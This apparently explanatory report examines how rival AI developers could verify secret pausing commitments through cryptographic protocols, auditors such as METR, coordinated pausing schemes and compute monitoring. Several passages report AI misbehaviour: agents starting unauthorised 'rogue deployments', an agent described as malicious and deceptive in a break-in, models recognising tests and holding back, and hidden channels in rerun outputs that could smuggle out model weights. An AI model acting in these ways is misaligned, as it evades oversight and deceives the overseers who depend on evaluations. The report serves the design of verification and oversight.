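B can't open both boxes. To do so, it would need to know which power of 2 gives each lock, and adding those powers would tell it which power gives 3. With long enough numbers, nobody can work that out in a reasonable time. A can't tell which lock B can open, because B's two numbers look equally random either way.

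The companies can use the same procedure to check whether either has reached its level. Each enters "yes" if it has not, so a joint yes means that neither has.

In *Comparing Information Without Leaking It*, Fagin, Naor and Winkler studied a related problem, in which two people want to know whether they have the same information. They judged solutions on whether the two people get the answer, whether they learn anything else, whether outsiders learn anything, and whether either person can profit by cheating. The two-box procedure does well on everything except cheating. A could put "yes" in the "no" box and "no" in the "yes" box, so that B's report would reveal B's own answer. B could also lie to A about the result.

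Stronger protocols require each company to prove at every step that it followed the rules. But with only two companies, no protocol can guarantee in general that both get the result, because whichever gets it first can stop before the other does. The agreement between A and B should therefore treat stopping early as a breach.

### What the answer gives away

Even a perfect protocol reveals its result, which each company can combine with its own number to learn about the other's. Suppose A's level is 180 and B's is 200, and they calculate the lower of the two, planning to stop there together. The result is 180. Because this is below B's own level, B knows that A's is exactly 180, while A learns only that B's is 180 or more. Calculating the average, 190, would reveal more, because each company could double it and subtract its own level to get the other's.

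Yes-or-no answers reveal less, but they add up. B could find A's level by asking whether it is at or below each of these numbers:

| Question | 200 | 150 | 175 | 188 | 182 | 179 | 181 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Levels left | 101 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Eight yes-or-no questions are always enough to find one of 201 values, because eight answers can distinguish 256 possibilities, while seven can distinguish only 128. B might not need A to agree to eight different questions. If the companies compare levels repeatedly and B can enter any number, B can narrow down A's level by entering 200, then 150, and so on. Each company should therefore have to prove that its input matches its registered seal.

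A single joint question is much safer. If the ceiling is 210 and the answer is yes, each company learns only that the other's level is one of 111 values. If the ceiling is 190, the answer is no. A learns that B's level is above 190, but B learns nothing about A, because B's level was enough to produce the "no". If the companies then ask again at 200, the answer is yes, and A learns that B's level is between 191 and 200.

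So A and B should fix the questions, including the ceiling, before either enters a number. They should also limit how many questions they ask, and prefer one joint yes-or-no answer to anything more detailed.

Checking every four weeks for two years whether either company has reached its level takes 26 checks. Ending the checks at the first "reached" limits what the answers can reveal, since there are then only 27 possible histories, one for each check at which it could happen and one in which it never does. B can still learn something by combining the answers with other information. If A has published a score of 176 and the check shows that neither company has reached its level, then A's level must be above 176. And if a check returns "reached", a company that has not reached its own level knows that the other has, whereas with five companies it would know only that at least one of the other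 four had.

### Splitting a secret among five holders

A might also want its sealed terms to open without its cooperation once its model reaches the trigger. The arrangement described earlier, in which any three of five holders can open the file, makes this possible through a method called secret sharing.

Suppose A shares the number 180 itself. A picks two random numbers, 50 and 20, and calculates 180 + 50*x* + 20*x*² for *x* = 1 to 5, keeping only the remainder after division by the prime number 307. The shares are 250, 53, 203, 86 and 9. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out its value at *x* = 0, which is the secret. For the first three holders, the calculation is 3 × 250 − 3 × 53 + 203 = 794, which leaves a remainder of 180 when divided by 307. The first two holders alone can't rule out any level, because each possible level fits some value of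 the third share.

Three shares are enough to reveal A's level whether or not its model has reached the trigger, so the holders have to decide whether it has, and the agreement should specify what evidence they need. One option uses the proofs described earlier, in which A shows after each test that its level is still above the latest score. The reviewer would send the holders a signed score, and each holder would release its share if A's proof did not arrive within, say, three days. No holder would need to know the level in advance.

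Three dishonest holders could open the document early, perhaps because B had paid them, and A might never find out. If three holders lost their shares, nobody could open it without A's help. Even the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its 2025 election and start again, because decrypting the votes required all three trustees' keys and one trustee had irretrievably lost theirs (IACR, 2025). The association decided to require only two of the three trustees in future.

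The table below assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share and a 5% chance of being willing to leak it, all independent of one another.

| Shares needed | Too many lost to open it | Enough leakers to open it early |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Three of five is the best compromise here, but the chances would not be independent if all five holders used the same software or answered to the same government. A could choose holders in different countries and let B nominate one or two. Because A could hand out worthless shares, the holders should use a version of the method that lets them check their shares against published values.

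### A conditional pledge for AI researchers

Individual researchers face a problem similar to that of A and B. Someone who stops work alone may lose their job and change nothing. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online post from May 2026, proposed a pledge under which every signatory would stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier laboratory signed. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or work only on safety. The post left N and K open and suggested seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

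Researchers would sign with their real names and prove where they worked, but the names would stay confidential unless the pledge took effect. A website would publish a running count for each laboratory under a label such as "Org. A". The author hoped the counts would show the public how many researchers were willing to make a sacrifice, and would give signatories time to prepare.

This is only a proposal. The author was not in a position to run it and wanted to survey researchers first, to find out whether any version would attract them. The post lists several barriers:

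- Signatories could lose income, their jobs or their reputations.
- Foreign researchers in the United States on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor.
- Researchers in China might face greater government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing a job.
- Some people might not sign because they doubted that a walkout would make AI safer.
- The organisers would have to verify each signatory's employer without alerting it, and the author knew of no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address.

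A commenter objected that progress might depend more on computing and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The commenter also estimated that the laboratories they trusted least were only two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need support from xAI's staff. The author replied that laboratories were generally thought to still need their researchers, but agreed that time might be running out for a walkout to have a major effect. Meta and xAI were already on the list.

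Requiring enough signatures at every laboratory makes the pledge fairer but much less likely to take effect. If each of the seven laboratories had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, there would be only a 21% chance that all seven did.

A manager could also use the public counts to identify their laboratory's label, by asking one loyal employee to sign and watching which count rose. The organisers could prevent this by calculating only whether every laboratory had reached N, but they would lose the publicity and the advance notice. An easier improvement would be to split the list of names among several holders, so that no single organiser could leak it.

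Some researchers have since spoken openly. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argued that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. Axios reports that one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. But signing a petition risks much less than walking out, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people would take the pledge.

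### When the input is false

Cryptography can guarantee that A and B calculate the answer correctly from the numbers they enter, but not that the numbers are true. If A's real level is 220 and it enters "yes" to the ceiling question, the companies will get a wrong answer even though the calculation is correct.

Requiring A to use the level in its registered seal prevents it from entering different levels on different days, but doesn't prevent it from entering a false test score. For example, A could enter 176 when its model scored 183.

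Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, examined this problem in a working system. In one example, an AI trading agent proves that a client's $7.35 million order is within a $10 million limit without revealing the size of the order. On one ordinary virtual processor, a proof for a number of this size takes 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 millisecond to check, and it occupies 608 bytes. The digit-by-digit method, which A used earlier to prove that its level was at most 190, is slower but still takes only about a fifth of a second for eight binary digits.

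Cost is therefore not the main obstacle. Gopalakrishna considers "source integrity" the main limitation, because a proof applies to the committed number, which may differ from the one in the company's records. One remedy is to run the proving program beside the database and have the database sign each commitment. Another is to run the program in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, which signs a statement identifying the program. Gopalakrishna tied this statement to the proof so that nobody could replace either separately, but tested the design only with a mock signing authority, not real hardware.

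Even real hardware would show only which program produced the number, and someone could still feed that program false data. The enclave would need its own encrypted connection to the original records. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that a program that fetches data from the web can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. If A's staff can edit the database of test scores, proving that 176 came from the database doesn't help B much. This is another reason for the outside reviewer to run the test and sign the score.

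The score can be misleading even when the reviewer calculates it correctly. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines audits in which a company uses cryptography to prove that a hidden model performs well on test data. The researchers built a model that got more than 99% of the audit data right but less than 30% of fresh data from the same source. Six of the nine published audit schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks.

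The company can cheat through its training data. In the simplest version, it trains the model on the audit examples with correct answers and, for each one, on very similar examples with wrong answers. The model learns to be right on the audit and wrong almost everywhere else. The company can still prove that it trained the model on this data and that the model passed. Standard statistical tests comparing the training and audit data did not detect the cheat.

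A would use the attack in reverse, to keep its score below the trigger. Luck and colleagues mainly tested decision trees, which are far simpler than language models, and had only preliminary results for neural networks. Still, a frontier developer would have no obvious difficulty training a model to fail a list of questions.

The proposed remedy is for the company to commit to the model before the auditor chooses fresh test data. With 10,000 samples, a model that passes has a true error rate no more than four percentage points above the permitted limit, except with a probability below 0.1%. With 40,000, the margin is two points. By the same formula, 500 samples would leave a margin of about 17 points. Fresh, difficult questions for frontier models are expensive to write, so the number of samples needed could be a serious constraint.

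The remedy also assumes that the test resembles the model's real work. If the model can recognise a test and hold back, fresh questions may not help. If A commits to a weaker model than the one it is training, the result will be accurate but will describe the wrong model. Governments would have the same difficulty checking each other's models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using enclaves to confirm that the code and weights under evaluation match those in training or deployment, but warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. It also notes that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, so confirming that the right model is being tested may not be enough.

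### Agreements that pay out automatically

A and B could make a payment depend on the answer. *zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) describes a system for confidential contracts that settle automatically. The parties translate their contract into code, sign it, and register a cryptographic commitment to it on a blockchain (a shared public record), along with a deposit. An outside evaluator collects the relevant facts and sends them to an enclave, which runs the code to calculate how fully the parties complied. A zero-knowledge proof links the result to the registered contract, and a program on the blockchain divides the deposit based on that result.

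Suppose A deposits $900 million and promises a six-week pause, but restarts after four weeks. If the contract divides the money in proportion to how much of the pause A completed, A gets $600 million back and B gets $300 million. The terms stay private, but anyone can see the size of the deposit and how the system divided it, so outsiders could guess that A had kept two-thirds of some promise.

A laptop takes about 0.3 seconds to produce the proof for registering the contract and 2.2 seconds to produce the proof for settling it. Neither proof shows that the evaluator's facts are true. Liu and Green's main example is a tenant's deposit, for which the landlord submits a report on the property's condition. If the tenant disputes the report, the money stays locked until an arbitrator signs a decision. A and B would also need an arbitrator if they disagreed about whether A had paused, and the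 arbitrator would probably have to see much of what they had used cryptography to hide.

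## Giving the terms to an auditor or a government

If an arbitrator may end up seeing A's secrets anyway, A could show them to a trusted third party at the start. This is an auditor, institute or agency that sees the private information and reports only the kind of conclusion that the parties agreed on beforehand. B has to trust it to be honest and competent, which is hard when it is a rival's auditor. But an auditor can do things that cryptography can't, like interviewing A's engineers or asking why a training run was renamed.

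The best evidence on how this works comes from METR. It is not publicly known to have held a secret pausing level for any developer, but since 2025 it has repeatedly read developers' private evidence and published conclusions about it. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a pilot of informal procedures, with no formal commitments on access. METR's terms with developers have improved since then, though unevenly.

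### A procedure for A

Suppose A and B agree on an auditor. A hands over the full text of its promise, including the 180, and the auditor countersigns the hash in the public register. A also provides the raw results of its own tests and a list of all its large training runs, including those for models it never plans to release. The auditor runs the index every four weeks with questions A has not seen, and may talk to staff without their managers present.

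After each test, the auditor sends B one of four sentences:

1. A has a pausing level of 210 or lower, and none of its models has reached it.
2. One of A's models has reached the level, and A has stopped training it.
3. One of A's models has reached the level, and A is still training it.
4. A has not given us the access we need to send you any of the other sentences.

A approves these sentences when it signs the contract, so it doesn't need to approve anything when its model scores 181. If the auditor wrote a new report each time and needed A's approval, A could delay the report B most needed. The auditor can still write longer reports, and A can remove trade secrets that fall into categories listed in the contract. The auditor would then add a redaction statement, a public note on whether A removed information and whether the removal affected the conclusions.

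Without the sentence about access, A's best response to a score of 181 would be to lock the auditor out. A might get two days to fix an honest mistake, such as an expired password, before the auditor has to tell B. If B hears nothing by the due date, it should assume that A has refused access.

Once a pause begins, four weeks between checks is too long. In the earlier example, A had to catch a cheat within 13 days of a six-week pause, so the auditor would need to check both companies at least weekly until it gave A permission to restart.

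### What auditors get to see

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Anthropic gave METR fairly good access for the review, including the full report, an internal critique of it, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report.

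METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. A's auditor could use one too, since it can't check everything. For example, it could ask, "Have you trained any large model that isn't on this list?" Even if the auditor can't check A's answer, someone could later prove it false. The public can't see the answers, though. METR was unable to publish Anthropic's, and METR's Lucas Sato wrote that METR had also removed details of the checklist from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.

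In early 2026 four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. A's auditor would need similar access, because A's promise covers models that may never reach the public. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The public report concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

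METR had much narrower access when it investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. The investigation covered only the period from 7 to 13 July of agents' activity that had started earlier and continued later, and METR could answer only seven agreed questions. OpenAI originally planned to give the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

METR could not query the model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. There was far too much text for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. METR estimated that the analysis used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI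 provided.

Limits on what an auditor can examine can do more harm than redactions, because the auditor has at least seen the redacted material. If A's auditor could examine only one model for one week, it might honestly report that A was below its level while A trained a stronger model in another data centre.

### What auditors get to publish

METR reviewed the redactions in Anthropic's 2025 report and found them justified on balance. It considered what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were good, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small and mostly covered technical details, such as how Anthropic filters its training data. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred.

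Only a few of the redactions affected METR's assessment: an estimate of the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used for Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic stated in the public version that it had shared this information with METR. In March 2026, METR (2026) applied the same four criteria to Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

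The review process also changed the 2025 report before the public saw it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The fixes improved the report, but they hide how good the company's reasoning was before the review.

METR found a better solution in May 2026, when it reviewed a section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended reading the original.

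In its original review, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had cited a survey of people who used the model internally. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the absence of any public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field supported it.

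METR had also seen private evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research.

A's auditor could also be convinced that A is below its level but find A's evidence weak. The contract should specify whether the auditor is certifying A's level or the quality of A's evidence. B mainly needs to know whether A is below the level, but if A's evidence is poor, B has a reason to ask for more tests.

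Anthropic cut much more from a METR report in November 2026. METR had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and gave it a report of about 100 pages. In posts that ETV Bharat reproduces, METR wrote that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's report, includes its redaction statement. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely. It added a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, though it could not even describe some redactions clearly without revealing secrets.

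Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could also use it to justify redacting information that was embarrassing, and only METR is in a position to tell the two cases apart.

METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI. METR considers this number very uncertain, and readers cannot recalculate it. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop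 progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

B would have to take much less on trust from A's auditor than METR's readers did from METR. Because A's trigger is clear, the auditor only has to report whether a score has reached 180, which takes one sentence however much A cuts from the supporting report. METR had to explain a trend with many causes, and those causes were trade secrets. A's auditor would have the same problem if the trigger were the speed of A's research.

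According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic added an unusual check to its August risk report. It gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether a draft section had omitted or over-redacted anything. The 24-minute review described the section as candid and largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident the model rated among the most informative. Anthropic published the criticism. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, as the review itself noted, but it can search far more material than a few visitors can.

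### Leaving without telling anyone

In the four-company exercise, no company had the right to approve METR's public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit certain reports for approval. But each company could redact or anonymise information about itself, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave silently at any point before it had approved the use of its private information.

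A silent exit helps companies that fail the audit, at the expense of honest ones that never took part. In the earlier example, 100 companies look like A and 40 of them are bound. Suppose half of each kind never sign up for an audit, for ordinary reasons. Of the 50 that do, all 20 bound companies pass, and the auditor catches 24 of the 30 unbound ones. If those 24 leave silently, B sees 26 passes, of which 20 are genuine, so a company that passes still has a 77% chance of being bound. But B can't tell the 24 that left from the 50 that never signed up, and only 20 of those 74 (27%) are bound. If B could see who had left, it would put the chance of being bound at 40% for companies that never signed up and zero for those that quit.

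The option would be worse in a promise that lasts two years. A could pass in January, reach 180 in June and leave, and B would keep relying on the January result. Regular statements with fixed due dates prevent this.

### Evaluators inside the company

A visiting auditor sees what the company has at the time of the visit. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies more permanently, and suggested METR as a candidate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access.

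Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, quotes two people who said both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control in negotiations as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

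Anthropic's eventual terms were closer to the essay. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and that METR may question these in public without revealing the missing information. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. (McCandlish described METR's study of research speed as separate from this programme.)

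METR is alone in the top tier of a three-tier system. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the bottom tier, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. Anthropic compares its approach to bank supervision, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks (UA.News, *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*). The comparison makes Anthropic's approach look stricter than it is, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

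The main advantage of embedded evaluators for A's promise is that they could notice within days that a paused run had restarted, without waiting for the next formal review. The ban on seeing a model's architecture might make it harder for them to confirm that the model they tested is the one in training.

Some of the safeguards the companies discussed would also make verification harder. Reuters reports that one idea was to have employees observe the evaluators at work. Staff will probably say less with a colleague listening, and METR had proposed private interviews the day before Anthropic's announcement. Another idea was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR could send different people to A and B, but someone would still have to see both sets of results to compare them.

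### One auditor for several developers

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which one developer's failed test could lead all developers to pause. If a frontier model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones. The other developers are told of the failure and pause similar work too. During the pause, the first developer investigates the failure and adds precautions. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

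The pause covers more than training. Developers would also hold back deployment, restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who is in charge:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who alerts the others | Who enforces the pause | Who allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Anyone can read the published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
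| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Under a mutual auditor scheme, each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, so rivals never have to inspect each other. "Coordinated Pausing" describes this as a particularly promising compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. Using a shared auditor might also reduce the antitrust risk. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but having companies scrutinise one another was among the least popular ideas.

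A shared auditor would know both the 180 and the 200, so it could confirm that both are below 210 without any cryptography. However, Alaga and Schuett assume a common danger threshold, while A and B have different ones. If everyone has to stop when A's model reaches 180, B has in effect agreed to stop at A's level without knowing what it is. If each company stops only at its own level, B can continue to 200 while A waits. A and B would have to choose between these rules before signing.

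A weaker company could also exploit a rule that stops everyone at once. Alaga and Schuett worry that a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause so it can catch up. Secret levels would make this easy. If B's best model scored 148 and A's scored 176, B could register a level of 150 and halt A within weeks. To prevent this, the auditor could refuse levels below, say, 170, or the level B registers could apply only to B.

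False alarms also become more likely as more companies take part. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of wrongly indicating that a model has reached its level, and each company tests 13 times a year. One company then has a 12% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and with five companies there is a 48% chance that a false alarm stops all of them. Requiring a second test before anyone pauses would cut this to less than 1% if the errors are independent, but would let a dangerous run continue for a few more days.

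Alaga and Schuett expect developers to hesitate before giving one auditor so much power, since a pause could cost them billions of dollars. Developers might accept it only if they trusted the auditor, the tests were objective and their main competitors joined. No such auditor exists yet. The closest example is METR's exercise with four companies, in which METR had no power to stop any of them and tried not to invite comparisons between them.

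| | Outside auditor | Embedded evaluators | Shared auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest example | METR's reviews of Anthropic | METR's six staff at Anthropic | METR's four-company exercise |
| When it would notice a breach | At the next review | Within days | Depends on its access |
| Can it compare A and B? | Only if both hire it | Not if each company demands exclusivity | Yes |
| Main weakness | Sees only a snapshot | May grow close to the company | One error or leak affects everyone |

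### A government as holder of the secret

Unlike METR, a government can pass a law requiring companies to cooperate. It also has long experience of keeping secrets. In early August 2026, the White House said it had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for assessing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, and that it did not plan to publish the details. According to Semafor, the government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The framework would cover only top-tier American models and exempt cheaper ones.

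AI safety advocates objected to the secrecy, arguing that nobody approves medicines or tests the safety of cars by secret methods, and that outsiders can't judge whether the government is able to assess the models properly. Semafor's commentary was less critical. It argued that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe, so the framework is mainly useful for giving the government early knowledge of what is coming. That knowledge could help with both cyber attack and defence, which the government would want to keep private anyway.

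This is a decent defence of a warning system, but it doesn't help A reassure B. Suppose A tells B that it has passed a secret government test, and B thinks the test is equally likely to pass 20% or 60% of unbound companies. The average is 40%, which is B's break-even rate, so the pass leaves B undecided. If the government published the method and it showed that the test passes only 20%, B would slow down, and A's scores could stay secret. There is therefore less reason to hide how a test works than to hide the scores, except where the questions are dangerous or easy to train on.

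A foreign B would have another reason to doubt, because the American government might want B to stop. The timing also doesn't suit a promise like A's, because a model that A submits 30 days before release has probably finished most of its training. A would never need to submit a model that it uses only internally.

President Trump and six technology executives, including the heads of Google, Anthropic and Meta, then signed a public agreement on 29 September. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. Under the accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. They should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls. A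 committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, so a company that never hires an auditor risks little under the Accord beyond bad publicity. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* adds that the text has no clear instructions for carrying out the reviews.

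An auditor's report to A's directors does not help B unless somebody passes it on. If A is hiring an external auditor anyway, it could also ask the auditor to check the pausing level along with the other controls and send B the agreed sentence every four weeks.

### Whom the auditor depends on

METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it has no obvious need for fees from the companies it assesses. But it uses large amounts of free model access from those companies, both for its own research and for evaluations.

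Auditors depend even more on companies giving them access. After the four-company exercise, METR wrote that its work relied on strong relationships with companies and that this had influenced how it designed and ran the process. Partly for this reason, it offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little to do with its main assessment. METR disclosed more about its compromises than most auditors would, and it stands by its conclusions.

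However, B can tolerate only a little leniency from an auditor. The verifier in the earlier example wrongly passes 20% of unbound companies. If it also passed a quarter of the 80% it catches, to stay on good terms with them, its rate of false passes would rise to 40%, and a pass would no longer persuade B.

A company's influence on a report can also be hard to see from outside. РБК-Україна reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the Hugging Face report and removed non-public information, although the researchers maintained that the main findings were unchanged. A company is much less able to change the tone of a sentence it approved a year earlier.

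Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and can stop inviting them. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection from retaliation by the companies. A and B could address some of this in their contract by requiring B to approve A's choice of auditor, and A to pay for the full two years in advance, with no refund if A ended the arrangement early.

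Staff ties are harder to regulate, since evaluators and developers need the same rare skills. An embedded evaluator may spend a year among A's staff and hope to join them. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. American financial auditing has a rule that would suit A and B. If a listed company hires a member of its audit team into a top finance job within a year of the audit, it must find a new audit firm.

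An auditor that knows several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR still had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes neither exposed sensitive information.

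A could avoid part of this risk by using the cryptographic proofs described earlier instead of telling the auditor its level. A thief could then steal A's scores from the auditor but not the level. The auditor would still need to read the rest of the promise.

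## Checking what the computers did

An auditor who tells B that A has stopped training depends heavily on what A's staff say and what A's software displays. The chips would be better evidence, but they are hard to check. A would presumably keep serving customers during a six-week pause, so its data centres would still be busy. A verifier would have to establish that the chips were only running finished models, which is called inference, without seeing A's models, code or customer data.

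Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this job into four parts. The verifier has to confirm that:

- A really did the work it declared.
- The declared work was allowed.
- A's known data centres did nothing else.
- A has no other data centres.

A cheater needs to beat only the weakest of these four checks, so a system that does three perfectly and one badly is still easy to cheat.

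### From a network cable to a verdict

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, has published a design that covers the first three parts. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, presents it as a working draft and invites readers to find the mistakes. Nobody has built the full system. It is meant for rival governments such as the United States and China, but A and a verifier acting for B could use it like this:

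1. A groups its AI chips into units with only a few cables to the outside world. Guards, cameras and sensors make sure that nothing gets in or out another way.
2. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, sits on each cable. It divides the traffic into segments and calculates a signed hash of each one.
3. The hashes go to the verifier. A receives a copy of the same signal and recalculates the hashes, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
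4. A stores the traffic itself, along with a log of what each part of it was, such as the answer to a customer's question.
5. Later, the verifier picks segments at random. A has to enter the original data into a sealed-off evaluation room inside its own data centre. If the data is missing or does not match its hash, A fails.
6. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, one each from A, the verifier and a third party. Each cluster reruns the declared work, compares the output with the recorded one, and checks that the work was allowed.
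7. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, the result leaves the room, and it need only list the segments that passed. If they disagree, nothing leaves and both sides investigate.

Suppose A disguises some training traffic as a customer's conversation. When the clusters run the declared model on the declared question, the answer differs from the one on record, and A has to explain why.

The design relies on parts that both sides can inspect, so neither has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya considers such trust close to impossible between rival nations, because researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Such a change is very hard to see even with an electron microscope. One of the parts both sides can inspect is the optical splitter, which lets each side see everything the other's devices send. In its simplest form,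 it is two glass fibres fused together so that light from one also enters the other.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which the verifier may not trust. A small trusted device therefore gives the powerful chip the inputs but withholds the output that the developer recorded, so that a rigged chip can't fake a match by copying it.

Reruns also need to give exactly the same output as the original, which is difficult because AI chips round their numbers and may add them in a different order each time. If the verifier tolerates small differences, A can hide messages in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that A could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a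 one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya argues that exact reruns are possible if A logs a few details, such as how many requests a chip handled at once, and has demonstrated this on a small model.

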